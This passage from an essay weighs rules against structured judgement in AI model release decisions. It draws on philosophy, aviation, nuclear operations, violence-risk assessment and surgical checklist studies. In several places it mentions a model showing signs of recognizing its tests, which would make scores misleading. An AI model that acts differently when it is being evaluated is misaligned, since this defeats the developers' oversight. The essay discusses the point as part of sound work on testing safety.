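Item 3 on the six-item release checklist is that the results fall below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving 20 percent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and the model solves 18 of 100.

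A cautious reviewer points out that a model whose true success rate is above 20 percent could score 18 by luck. The developer therefore adds a rule that the top of the 95 percent confidence interval must also be below the threshold. By the usual approximation, the interval is 0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100), or about 10 to 26 percent, so the model does not pass. The highest passing score is now 13. The rule works well because any two people who do the arithmetic correctly will agree on the result.

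But the formula treats the 100 tasks as a fair sample of the tasks that matter. If the testers took them from textbooks, and making a weapon depends on tricks that nobody has published, the result will be precise but won't measure the ability that matters. The developer could require two specialists to approve the tasks, but somebody would then have to decide who counts as a specialist. A rule demanding ten years' experience would not settle whether ten years with plant viruses is enough.

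Deciding whether the testers ran the test well enough raises the same difficulty. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. So the number of tries could decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The right number depends on how persistent a real attacker would be and whether the attacker could tell a good answer from a bad one. A protocol can specify ten tries, but whoever writes it has to judge both of these first.

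In this example, the regress is a practical problem, but the same gap doesn't keep reopening. The rule about confidence intervals settled the worry about luck for good. Whether the test measures what people are afraid of is harder to settle, and further rules mostly leave that question to the specialists or to whoever picks the specialists.

### Why chess and arithmetic survive

People add up bills and play chess by following rules, and they rarely disagree about whether someone has followed them, so the regress does not show that rules are useless. Wittgenstein used addition and chess as examples and did not think his paradox undermined either. He wrote that the order "add 3" completely determines every step for people who have all been trained to take the same steps.

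Wittgenstein also answered the paradox as soon as he had stated it. He argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. Someone who follows a signpost has learned to respond to signposts and lives among people who regularly use them. If you keep asking why she goes the way it points, she will run out of reasons but still go that way, which is what Wittgenstein called obeying the rule "blindly."

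That makes him hard to cite in support of the view that every rule needs a fresh act of judgement, because he thinks training and custom end the regress. An airline captain who has trained with the same controls as her colleagues doesn't need a theory of what "flaps set" means. AI testers have much less shared practice to rely on, because many of their tests are new and they have had little time to develop a common understanding of what counts as a fair attempt. The regress should therefore concern an AI developer more than an airline, though less so as testers come to share training and standards.

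But custom doesn't guarantee safety. The crews who answered checklist items without looking at the controls were also following a custom. Wittgenstein explains how people can agree on what a rule requires, but a rule they agree on can still miss the danger.

Another limit of checklists is that they can establish whether a team took the required steps but not whether the model is safe, much as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal but not which are good. The comparison is imperfect, because chess programs now find good moves by calculation and beat every human player. But their programmers could see which versions won over enormous numbers of games, while AI developers have no such record of releases that ended in catastrophe.

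Another way to escape the regress is to stop treating trust in a test as a chain, in which each rule depends on a further rule to certify it. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, whom Haack quotes in *From the Chain to the Cable*, thought philosophical reasoning should be more like a cable, whose fibres may be slender as long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected. A team might trust its tasks because a model known to be weak did badly on them, experts found them hard, and an unrelated test ranked the same models in the same order. None of these reasons is a higher rule, and together they can justify a good deal of confidence, though somebody still has to decide how much.

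### Skill and habit

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made his own regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule in one's head and then carrying it out. People can consult rules well or stupidly. If consulting a rule well meant first consulting another rule, that rule would have to be consulted well too, and so on, so nobody could ever start acting.

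Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in the way a person acts. When people act out of habit, each performance copies the one before, whereas a skilled person keeps adjusting and learning. His example was a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests his footing and is ready for trouble. He thinks about what he is doing but doesn't need to recite instructions to himself.

A pilot who runs a checklist without thinking may fail to act when something is wrong. Two pilots may answer "set" at the same speed and in the same tone, one out of habit and the other with attention. When the flaps are where they should be, nobody can tell the two apart, because they differ in what they would do if the flaps were in the wrong position. A clean run or a completed form is therefore poor evidence of attention.

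In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson dispute Ryle's argument. They hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. They think Ryle's regress argument fails because people can use such knowledge without first contemplating it, as they do when they turn a knob to open a door.

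Stanley and Williamson treat skill as knowledge of facts, but they add that a person must grasp those facts in a practical way, which reading a developer's manual doesn't ensure. Their dispute with Ryle matters to theories of knowledge but changes little here, because neither view implies that reading the protocol is enough to make a novice a good tester.

### Real doubt

A skilled tester could run every test with care and still not be trying to find anything out, because she takes it for granted that the model is safe. She would lack the doubt that Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), considered necessary for inquiry. He described belief as a habit that guides action, and doubt as an irritation that makes people struggle until they reach a belief again. He called this struggle inquiry, and argued that writing down a question isn't enough to start it, because "There must be a real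 and living doubt."

That directly challenges checklists, which consist largely of written questions. Peirce also mocked the philosopher Francis Bacon for thinking that scientists could finish physical science in a few years by entering the results of some crude experiments in blank forms and checking off by rule whatever they had disproved.

But Peirce saw value in rules of reasoning. He thought the astronomer Kepler blundered through 22 hypotheses about the orbit of Mars before reaching the right one, which a person trained in modern logic would have tried almost at once. In his view, studying the principles of reasoning does little for people in routine work and helps most in unfamiliar fields, where experience does not keep correcting mistakes.

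This seems to contradict Kaplow's analysis, which favoured rules for common situations and standards for rare ones, only because the two were writing about different things. Kaplow's rules specify what people must do, while Peirce's principles are assumptions people use to draw conclusions from evidence. Someone who sees a spinning copper disk stop between the poles of a magnet, and infers that every copper disk would stop, assumes that what is true of one piece of copper is true of another. Peirce noted that the same assumption would be less safe for brass. The hasty team likewise assumed that what was true of an early version of its model was true of the final one.

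On Peirce's account, inquiry ends when doubt ends, even if the resulting belief is false, so a team that feels no doubt has nothing to inquire into. John Dewey, another American philosopher, avoided this problem by locating uncertainty in the situation as well as in people's feelings. In *How We Think* (1910), he gave the example of a traveller who comes to an unfamiliar fork in the road and has to look for evidence about which way to go. His *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938) defines inquiry as the controlled process of turning an unsettled situation into a settled one. A developer whose new model has unknown abilities is in an unsettled situation even if no one on the staff feels unsure, and it remains unsettled if the team ticks the form and carries on.

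More recently, the philosopher Jane Friedman has argued in papers such as *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that inquiring into a question means having it open in one's mind, as a curious or wondering person does. She also thinks people should not inquire into a question while believing they have the answer. If she and Peirce are right, and genuine risk assessment is a kind of inquiry, then someone who ticks items without an open question in mind is not genuinely assessing risk.

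### Confident checkers

Critics of Friedman's view have pointed out that double-checking is a problem for this conclusion. A captain who believes the flaps are set will look at them anyway. If she isn't inquiring when she does this, then most people who use checklists well aren't inquiring either.

In manuscripts from 1873, Peirce noted that doubt has degrees and shows in what people do. Someone certain that an insurance company will honour its policies will pay the full price for one, while someone who sees a risk that the company will fail will pay less. By this standard, a captain who looks at the flaps and would stop the takeoff if they were wrong still has some doubt, even if she would say she was sure.

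A tiny doubt can be worth acting on. If the flaps are set wrong once in 10,000 takeoffs and a glance takes two seconds, crews spend about five and a half hours checking for each error they catch, which is a very small burden compared with a crash.

So "no open question" is better taken to mean that nothing the person might find would change what she does, however sure she feels. The charge then no longer applies to the confident captain, but it still applies to a pilot who says "set" without looking.

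### Sham reasoning

People also lack an open question when they have already decided what the answer will be. Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on "Sham Reasoning"* (2024) reprints a passage in which Peirce described people who check where a method will lead before they agree to use it. He called this sham reasoning, because "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be," and he blamed it on mixing inquiry with questions of conduct. He thought that people eventually come to see reasoning as decoration, want it to be simple, and hire a specialist when it has to be complicated.

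The philosopher Haack (1995), who developed the idea of sham reasoning, describes it as trying to make a case for a conclusion the reasoner fixed in advance. In an essay quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Sham Inquiry*, she adds that no evidence or argument could shift the reasoner's commitment. She also describes a fake reasoner, who doesn't care whether a claim is true and argues for it because doing so benefits them.

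A manager who is certain that a model is safe and orders a review to confirm it is a sham reasoner. A consultant who would approve anything for the fee is a fake reasoner. A bored employee who rushes through the checklist is neither, because he isn't arguing for a conclusion. More time or a better form might help him, but the manager would only use them to build a more impressive case.

Peirce's remedy for sham reasoning supports fixed procedures. He thought scientists must fully commit to accepting an experiment's result before they know what it will be. A developer does something similar if it sets its tasks, threshold and number of tries before it sees any results. If it instead decides afterwards which tests count, it can keep the ones the model passed. The danger of sham reasoning is therefore a reason to limit discretion, much like Schauer's argument about people under pressure. It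 counts against a fixed procedure only if people chose that procedure because they knew what result it would give.

Peirce was talking about science, and he recognized that people are more reluctant to follow a method wherever it leads when deciding how to act. A release decision involves both science and action, and a one-sided rule allows for that by leaving leaders free to refuse a release after a pass.

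### Who has to hold the question open

Hutchins's navigation team showed that not everyone in an organization has to treat the question as unsettled. Peirce gives this some support. He thought the problem was how to settle belief in a community, not just in one person, because people who cling to an opinion keep meeting others who think differently, and begin to doubt. An outside reviewer can therefore raise doubts that a confident team lacks, but only if the reviewer is free to disagree and the team listens.

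A community can settle its beliefs without inquiring. In what Peirce called the method of authority, an institution lays down the correct opinion and suppresses the others. The institution can't apply this method wrongly, because its own opinion is the only test. The method of science instead tests beliefs against something outside human opinion. A developer moves towards the method of authority if "safe to release" comes to mean only that the form is complete, because then nothing anyone learned about the model could show that the team had made a mistake.

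Even if a person who ticks boxes isn't inquiring, the process they belong to can still be an inquiry if the results reach someone who is still considering the question and can act on the answer. The risk is that each person will tick their own boxes and assume someone else is considering the question.

### How much judgement, and where

Kant's argument holds with Wittgenstein's correction. Somebody has to judge wherever training and custom don't already settle how to apply a rule, and with new AI models this will happen at some point in almost any release procedure. But the argument doesn't show whether that point is when specialists choose the tasks, when a tester notices a strange answer, or when an officer decides whether to sign. Nor does it show how much judgement is needed, since a developer could meet its requirement with one afternoon of careful thought a year and still have a very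 bad procedure.

The philosophers' conclusion is also compatible with the evidence for formulas. Dawes, too, relied on people to describe each case, and objected only to letting them reach a verdict from the description. Kant's argument shows that somebody must decide whether a test fits the model, but it gives no reason to expect them to decide well.

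## The case for procedures that structure judgement

If a release decision requires judgement at some point, the developer can at least help the person making it to judge well. It can require her to examine certain evidence in a set order and write down what she made of it, then leave the conclusion to her. People who favour this approach agree with Kant that applying any list takes judgement. They also accept much of the evidence for formulas, because it shows how poorly people combine information when they aren't required to do it systematically.

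The case for procedures that structure judgement depends on saying what a procedure should set in advance and what it should leave open. Proponents have given fairly specific answers, based mostly on studies of ordinary workplaces, cockpits, nuclear control rooms and psychiatric clinics.

### Two models of safety rules

Andrew Hale and David Borys contrast two models in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), their two-part review of research on workplace safety rules. In the top-down model, experts work out the best way to do a job and managers impose it on workers, treating violations as bad behaviour to detect and suppress. In the bottom-up model, the people who do the job are the experts. Written rules are general and real situations vary, so much of a worker's competence lies in adapting the rules, and some violations are unavoidable and even necessary.

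Hale and Borys saw strengths and weaknesses in both. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, list them in full, and the main ones are these:

| | Top-down model | Bottom-up model |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Regulators can check written rules; everyone knows what follows from breaking them; novices can follow them | Draws on workers' experience; copes with exceptions; rules change as the work changes |
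| Weaknesses | Treats workers as robots; assumes violations are deliberate; deals with exceptions only by adding more rules; rarely revises a rule until something goes wrong | Outsiders can't see the rules; novices struggle to learn them; the organization neglects them; expert and ignorant departures look alike |

The last weakness on the bottom-up side could do a lot of damage at an AI developer. Suppose one tester skips a task because she knows the model saw the answer during training, which improves the test, while another skips it because it takes all afternoon, which spoils the test. If neither writes down a reason, their manager will see the same gap in both sets of results.

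Most workplaces already mix the models. In *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues studied health care, construction and logistics, and found that workers in all three combined formal rules with experience and what colleagues had taught them. Organizations relied more on top-down rules where they controlled the environment, and gave experts more freedom where conditions kept changing. Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards points to much the same division.

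### Maintaining the rules

Hale and Borys try to keep the strengths of both models by treating a rule as something that needs maintenance. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams set out this process as a loop of nine steps. For a rule already in use, supervisors watch how people apply it and evaluate how well it works, looking at errors, violations and exceptions. If people break a good rule, supervisors enforce it, and staff deal with exceptions as they arise. If the rule is bad or unnecessary, supervisors redesign or scrap it.

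To redesign a rule, the organization again works out what the activity involves and what could go wrong, then decides which safeguards need a rule at all. It writes, tests and approves the rule, trains people to use and adapt it, and resumes monitoring. The people who follow the rule help to evaluate and rewrite it. Hale and colleagues think this involvement matters most with professionals such as pilots and doctors, who tend to see outsiders' rules as oversimplified.

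They also distinguish three kinds of rule by how much freedom each leaves. A goal states a result, a process rule states how to work out what to do, and an action rule states what to do. For the item about attacking the safeguards on the six-item release checklist, a developer might write:

- Goal: a skilled attacker should not get past the safeguards within a week.
- Process rule: people who did not build the safeguards must attack them and record every method they tried.
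- Action rule: testers must try these 500 prompts.

Hale and colleagues expect action rules to multiply and run into more exceptions, whereas goals and process rules need fewer exceptions but leave people less certain what to do. The process rule here is a good example of structured judgement because it specifies who has to look and what they have to record, but lets them decide what to try.

Small businesses often find process rules hard to understand and would like an inspector to tell them exactly what to do. A small AI company without specialist staff might be in the same position. Process rules are also unsuited to emergencies, when people have little time to decide and need action rules worked out in advance.

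The framework is demanding for managers, and Hale and Borys proposed it for field testing, so it was not yet proven. Part of it has some support from *Mind the gap* (Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, 2017), a study of a Norwegian company that builds concrete structures for the oil and gas industry. How the company involved people in writing its safety rules affected how far they felt the rules were theirs, which in turn affected whether they followed them. But one senior executive thought it was impractical to consult the thousands of workers hired for each project: "We cannot go out in the street and ask them what they think."

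Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues examined what happens when rules are not maintained. They interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations. In nearly all of them, following the rules hindered safety, productivity or the building of expertise. In 22 of these situations, the airmen had found their own helpful routine. Some routines were harmless, such as using a single sheet of paper to replace most of the administrative work of requesting land for an exercise. Twelve of the 22 broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of those.

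The researchers judged that four of the routines slightly increased risk and four reduced it. That is a better record than the top-down model would predict, but the researchers scored the effects themselves from the airmen's own accounts, and they had picked the squadron for its ingenuity. More worryingly, the squadron had checked only one of the 22 routines for new dangers. The airmen had good reasons to adapt, but they could not get a second opinion on an adaptation without admitting to a violation.

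A rule can also fail without anyone hiding anything. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), a researcher spent three months at a water utility, some of that time riding along with repair crews. Crews often stopped work, usually by passing the job to another crew, and saw this as finding the best way to get it done. Safety procedures sometimes made them think about stopping but seldom made them stop. If one crew could not follow a procedure at a site, the next crew probably could not either, so stopping seemed pointless.

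An AI developer's form might similarly require a team to halt if it has no suitable test for some danger. The team is much more likely to comply if it can ask an outside laboratory that has such a test to assess the danger.

### Failing to adapt and adapting badly

Hale and Borys built on the work of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who describes a double bind in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003). Someone who sticks to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation may cause an accident, and people will blame her for being inflexible. If she departs from it without knowing enough, she may also cause an accident, and people will blame her for breaking the rules.

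When managers reduce one of these failures, they can easily increase the other. Suppose that staff meet 100 unusual situations, 20 of which call for a departure from the procedure. Under strict managers, they depart in only 5 and are right in 4, so they fail to adapt 16 times and depart needlessly once. Under relaxed managers, they depart in 50 and are right in 18, so they fail to adapt only twice but depart needlessly 32 times. If training makes them better at telling the situations apart, they might depart in 20 and be right in 17, which leaves three mistakes of each kind. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Dekker wants organizations to develop people's skill at adapting. He concedes that nobody knows very well how to teach it. One promising idea, proposed by an airline pilot and researcher, is to teach crews which tasks to drop first when they have too much to do.

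Dekker's main example of rigid rule-following is weaker than it looks. In 1998 the crew of a Swissair airliner smelled smoke after leaving New York and headed for Halifax, Nova Scotia. According to the newspaper report that Dekker used, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the smoke checklists. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. But the Transportation Safety Board of Canada later concluded that the fire spread too fast for the crew to have landed safely at Halifax, even if they had started down at the first sign of trouble. The captain may have been wrong to wait, but the crash doesn't show that the co-pilot's plan would have worked.

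Dekker is more convincing when he criticizes the evidence for strict compliance. A study for an aircraft manufacturer had named pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, but that finding doesn't show how often pilots depart from procedure on flights that land safely. If they do so just as often, the departures can't explain the accidents. The same objection applies to stories about people who broke the rules and survived, since those stories leave out the many ordinary days on which the rule was right.

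### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Simulators avoid this problem because researchers can put many crews through the same emergency and observe all of them, whatever the outcome. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) did this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. Reactor operators are a hard test of the view that procedures need judgement, because in an emergency they follow very detailed written instructions step by step.

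The researchers designed two emergencies to be demanding and ran them on training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant faced each emergency, for a total of 38 runs. In one emergency, coolant leaked from the high-pressure system around the reactor into a connected system built for low pressure, from which it could escape outside the containment building. In the other, the plant lost the supply of water that normally carries heat away from the reactor.

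The crews had procedures throughout, but following them wasn't enough. They had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong, including from readings that the current step didn't mention. They also had to judge whether the procedure's actions would achieve their purpose in this situation, and plan a response where the procedure left a gap. Crews that did this could handle parts of the emergency that the written instructions hadn't fully covered.

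The study therefore gives Kant's argument some empirical support in a setting where designers had tried hard to anticipate everything. It doesn't show that crews would do better without procedures, because no crew worked without them. It also doesn't show how common such gaps are, because Roth and colleagues looked for difficult cases. And unlike AI testers, the operators had trained for years on a machine with well-understood physics.

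### Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 flown by US Airways hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. What the crew did differs from the popular account, in which the captain ignored the checklist and trusted his experience.

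According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, Captain Chesley Sullenberger switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. He then took over the controls and asked the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, to get out the checklist for losing thrust in both engines. Skiles began the first of its three parts while Sullenberger flew.

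*A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an accident summary, explains that the checklist's designers had assumed the engines would fail above 20,000 feet. The aircraft never got much above 3,000 feet, and the pilots completed most of the checklist's first part but had no time for the other two. Both pilots realized they were flying too slowly for the best chance of restarting the engines and were too low to gain the speed by diving.

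The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), credits the survival of everyone on board partly to the crew's decisions and teamwork. It also credits luck, because rescuers were close by and the aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, though the route did not require it.

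Sullenberger's clearest useful departure from the list's order was to start the auxiliary power unit early. This maintained the aircraft's electrical supply and so preserved the computer protections that help prevent a stall. In a letter with its recommendations, the NTSB pointed out that Skiles, following the list as written, spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. This could not have worked, because the birds had damaged the machinery and the fuel had never stopped burning. Without an instrument to diagnose the damage, the pilots had no way of knowing this, so better judgement would not have saved those seconds.

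The NTSB found that the checklist, though it didn't fully apply, was the most suitable one in the handbook, and that the crew had followed company procedure in using it. It added that they would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude. It asked for guidelines on designing emergency checklists, and did not conclude that crews should rely less on them. The guidelines would cover length, the order of critical items (with the auxiliary power unit as an example), and "gates" that let a crew leave a section that doesn't apply.

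So the accident supports both structured judgement and better rules. The captain recognized one step that couldn't wait and gave the rest of the list to a colleague. Now that everyone knows the step was urgent, a designer can move it to the top so the next captain won't have to think of it. Gates are the more useful idea for AI developers. On a release form, a team could record, before any scores, whether the model showed signs of recognizing the tests. If it did, the team would skip the scoring section and take the results to a specialist.

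### How a clinician rates the risk of violence

Pilots and reactor operators mostly adapt procedures that other people wrote to be followed. Structured professional judgement builds the discretion in from the start. Psychologists developed it in the 1990s for questions such as whether a patient is likely to be violent after leaving hospital, and its best-known tool is the HCR-20, named after its 20 historical, clinical and risk-management factors. In the third version, published by Kevin Douglas and colleagues in 2013, an assessor takes seven steps:

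1. She gathers information from interviews, records and people who know the patient.
2. She decides whether each factor is present, partly present or absent. Ten concern the past, such as earlier violence. Five concern the patient's recent state, such as violent thoughts, and five the circumstances he will live in, such as housing and stress.
3. She judges how relevant each factor is to this patient. He may drink heavily, for example, although drinking has never had anything to do with his violence.
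4. She writes an explanation of why he has been violent.
5. She describes how he might be violent again, against whom and how soon.
6. She plans treatment, supervision and other ways of preventing it.
7. She gives a final rating of low, moderate or high, along with her views on how severe and how imminent the violence might be.

The manual gives no formula for the last step. An assessor may rate a patient with few risk factors as high risk if, say, he has made a credible threat to kill someone. By contrast, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is purely statistical. It has 12 items with fixed weights, and the total places a person in one of nine groups, each with a known rate of reoffending in the designers' sample.

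Yang, Wong and Coid pooled studies of nine such tools in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (2010) and found that they all predicted violence about equally well, at a moderate level. This is weak evidence that the two approaches work equally well, because much of the research on the HCR-20 uses the sum of its item scores instead of the assessor's final rating. Researchers use the sum because it is easier to analyse, although assessors are not supposed to add up the scores. Comparing that sum with another tool's score is a comparison of two formulas and provides little evidence about judgement.

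Studies of the final ratings are more informative. In 2003 Douglas and two colleagues followed 100 forensic psychiatric patients and found that assessors' final ratings predicted violence in the community, adding to what the item scores alone predicted. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's larger review, *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2009), was less favourable. It compared how far apart different methods placed offenders who committed another sexual offence and those who did not. The gap averaged 0.67 standard deviations for statistical tools, 0.46 for structured professional judgement and 0.42 for unaided judgement. Only a handful of studies had tested structured judgement, so its figure is uncertain, but it was much closer to the figure for unaided judgement than to the one for statistical tools.

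Accuracy alone therefore isn't a strong reason to prefer the HCR-20 to a formula. A better reason is that a hospital needs more than a rating. It also needs to know what might set a patient off and what would keep him safe. An assessor who has done steps 4 to 6 has at least tried to work this out, and nobody can read it off a total score. A developer deciding which safeguards to add also needs an explanation, because it can't work out which requests to block from a model's score of 18 percent.

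Violence assessors have a large advantage over AI developers because researchers chose the 20 factors after studying many people who had or had not become violent. A list of 20 warning signs for AI catastrophe would rest on argument rather than this kind of evidence, even if it used the same format.

### Rating the parts before the whole

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a method that depends less on knowing the right factors. They recommended it for choices such as whether to buy another company. The protocol aims to stop people from forming an overall impression early and then interpreting all the evidence in light of it.

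Before they look at the evidence, the decision makers agree on a short list of assessments that should determine the choice. Analysts then work on each assessment separately, preferably without knowing the results of the others. They base each rating on facts and, where they can, on comparison with similar cases. For example, a rating might place the target company's management in the top quarter of firms the buyer has considered. The committee then discusses the assessments one at a time, and members write down their own ratings before each discussion. After the last assessment, they look at all the ratings together and discuss whether to go ahead. They can use intuition at that point and don't have to follow a formula.

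The separation matters because correlated errors make an average less precise. Suppose a committee gives six ratings, each with a typical error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of √(1/6), or about 0.41. If a good first impression pushes all six ratings in the same direction, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error of the average is √((1 + 5 × 0.6)/6), or about 0.82, which is twice as large for the same amount of work.

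The protocol grew out of a system that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been chatting with recruits and then giving a general impression of how well they would do, but these impressions were almost useless. Kahneman told them to ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and to score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

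The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the interviewers' final intuitive rating predicted it just as well. Their intuition had improved because they had to give the six ratings first. This is the strongest single result in favour of this approach, but interviewing recruits is very different from deciding whether to release an AI model.

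A release committee using the protocol might separately rate how much a model could help with weapons, how much it could help with cyberattacks, how well its safeguards held up, and how good the testing was. It helps to leave the overall judgement to people, because they can see that reassuring ratings for weapons and cyberattacks mean little if the tests were poor. A simple sum would let three good ratings outweigh the bad one.

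### When people overrule the tool

Defenders of formulas would reply that the separate ratings should stay, since even Dawes wanted people to describe each case, but that the discussion at the end should be removed. They would argue that with any freedom in the final step, fatigue, prejudice and pressure to meet the launch date could again affect the answer.

One experiment suggests that experts are less biased when their procedures leave them less discretion. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to assign higher risk scores. The difference was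 larger on a measure of psychopathic personality, which requires a good deal of judgement, than on a tool that mostly counts facts such as age and previous convictions. Both instruments were structured, so structure alone did not eliminate the bias.

Studies of overrides, in which a person changes a tool's result, support the same conclusion. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which professionals could adjust a statistical tool's rating of a sexual offender, and the adjusted ratings were less accurate in all three. Thomas Cohen and colleagues studied federal probation officers in the United States in 2016. The officers overrode the tool for about one offender in ten, nearly always to assign a higher risk, but those offenders reoffended at rates closer to the tool's original prediction.

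The same pattern appears outside criminal justice, in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire someone with a poor test result over someone with a better one, and managers who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

These findings count against letting people overrule a tool whenever they feel they should, as we would expect from the broken-leg argument. Overrides also seem to follow incentives. Probation officers may end up in the news if they rate someone's risk too low, but they rarely hear about it if they rate it too high. An AI developer with a launch planned would mostly have the opposite incentive, to treat a bad result as an exception.

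But overrides can work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were more likely to go against the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right.

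Unlike a manager with a hunch about an applicant, the call workers had relevant information that the faulty score left out. They had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records themselves. They also needed a supervisor's approval to override the most serious recommendations, so they had to be able to explain those decisions.

A developer can set similar conditions. It can require a reviewer who disagrees with the results to name a specific fact that the tests missed, and have someone with no stake in the launch date confirm that fact. If the reviewer can use such facts only to delay a release, as the one-sided rule requires, the company's incentives will have less influence. The developer still couldn't do what Cohen did and wait to see who was right about the danger. But it could find out whether the facts that reviewers cited were true, such as whether a model had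 recognized its tests, and after a few dozen cases it would have some idea whose objections to take seriously.

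## Whether a checklist works when people only complete it

An organization can't choose how much attention its staff give a checklist. That may not matter much if the benefit comes from the steps themselves. An antibiotic, for example, protects a patient whether or not the nurse who gave it was thinking about infection. But if a checklist helps mainly by making people stop and think, merely completing it adds paperwork and brings little benefit.

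The best evidence comes from surgery, because hospitals perform a great many operations and know which patients died. But the best-known studies of the main surgical checklist have conflicting results.

### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, just before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items concern a definite step, such as giving an antibiotic within the hour before the incision. Others start a conversation. For example, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes any difficult steps ahead.

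Haynes, Weiser, Gawande and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the list in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They recorded deaths and major complications for a few months before introducing the list and again afterwards.

Many hospitals and governments soon adopted the list. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before a checklist was introduced with three months after at 101 of the province's hospitals.

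The third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), was a randomized trial in Norway. In its stepped-wedge design, five surgical specialties at two hospitals all began without the checklist, then adopted it one at a time in random order, three or four weeks apart.

| | Operations before and after | Complications | Deaths |
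|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% → 12.4% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The two changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway were not statistically significant. The other changes were much larger than chance would normally produce.

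### Why the results differ

Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so something other than the list could have caused the improvement. They kept the study under a year because surgery was unlikely to improve so much by itself in that time. But before the hospitals started using the list, the researchers also told each local leader where the hospital had been falling short, and staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. People may also take more care when they know that someone is studying them. The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

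The Ontario study also lacked a comparison group, but it covered ordinary hospitals that had not volunteered for a research project. Its patients were also different. About 60 percent went home the same day and a fifth had eye procedures, so few were likely to die.

Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, is therefore a bigger problem than the huge number of operations suggests. Urbach and colleagues rightly say that low power can't explain why they failed to find the large benefits reported elsewhere. Their results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, which rules out a halving. But the fall they observed, from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months if it were real. By the usual formula, a study would need about 295,000 operations in each period to have an 80 percent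 chance of detecting a fall that size. The Ontario study had little more than a third of that, so it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

Complications barely changed, and that result is harder to explain away. But the researchers took them from administrative records, which they concede are less reliable than following patients or reading their charts.

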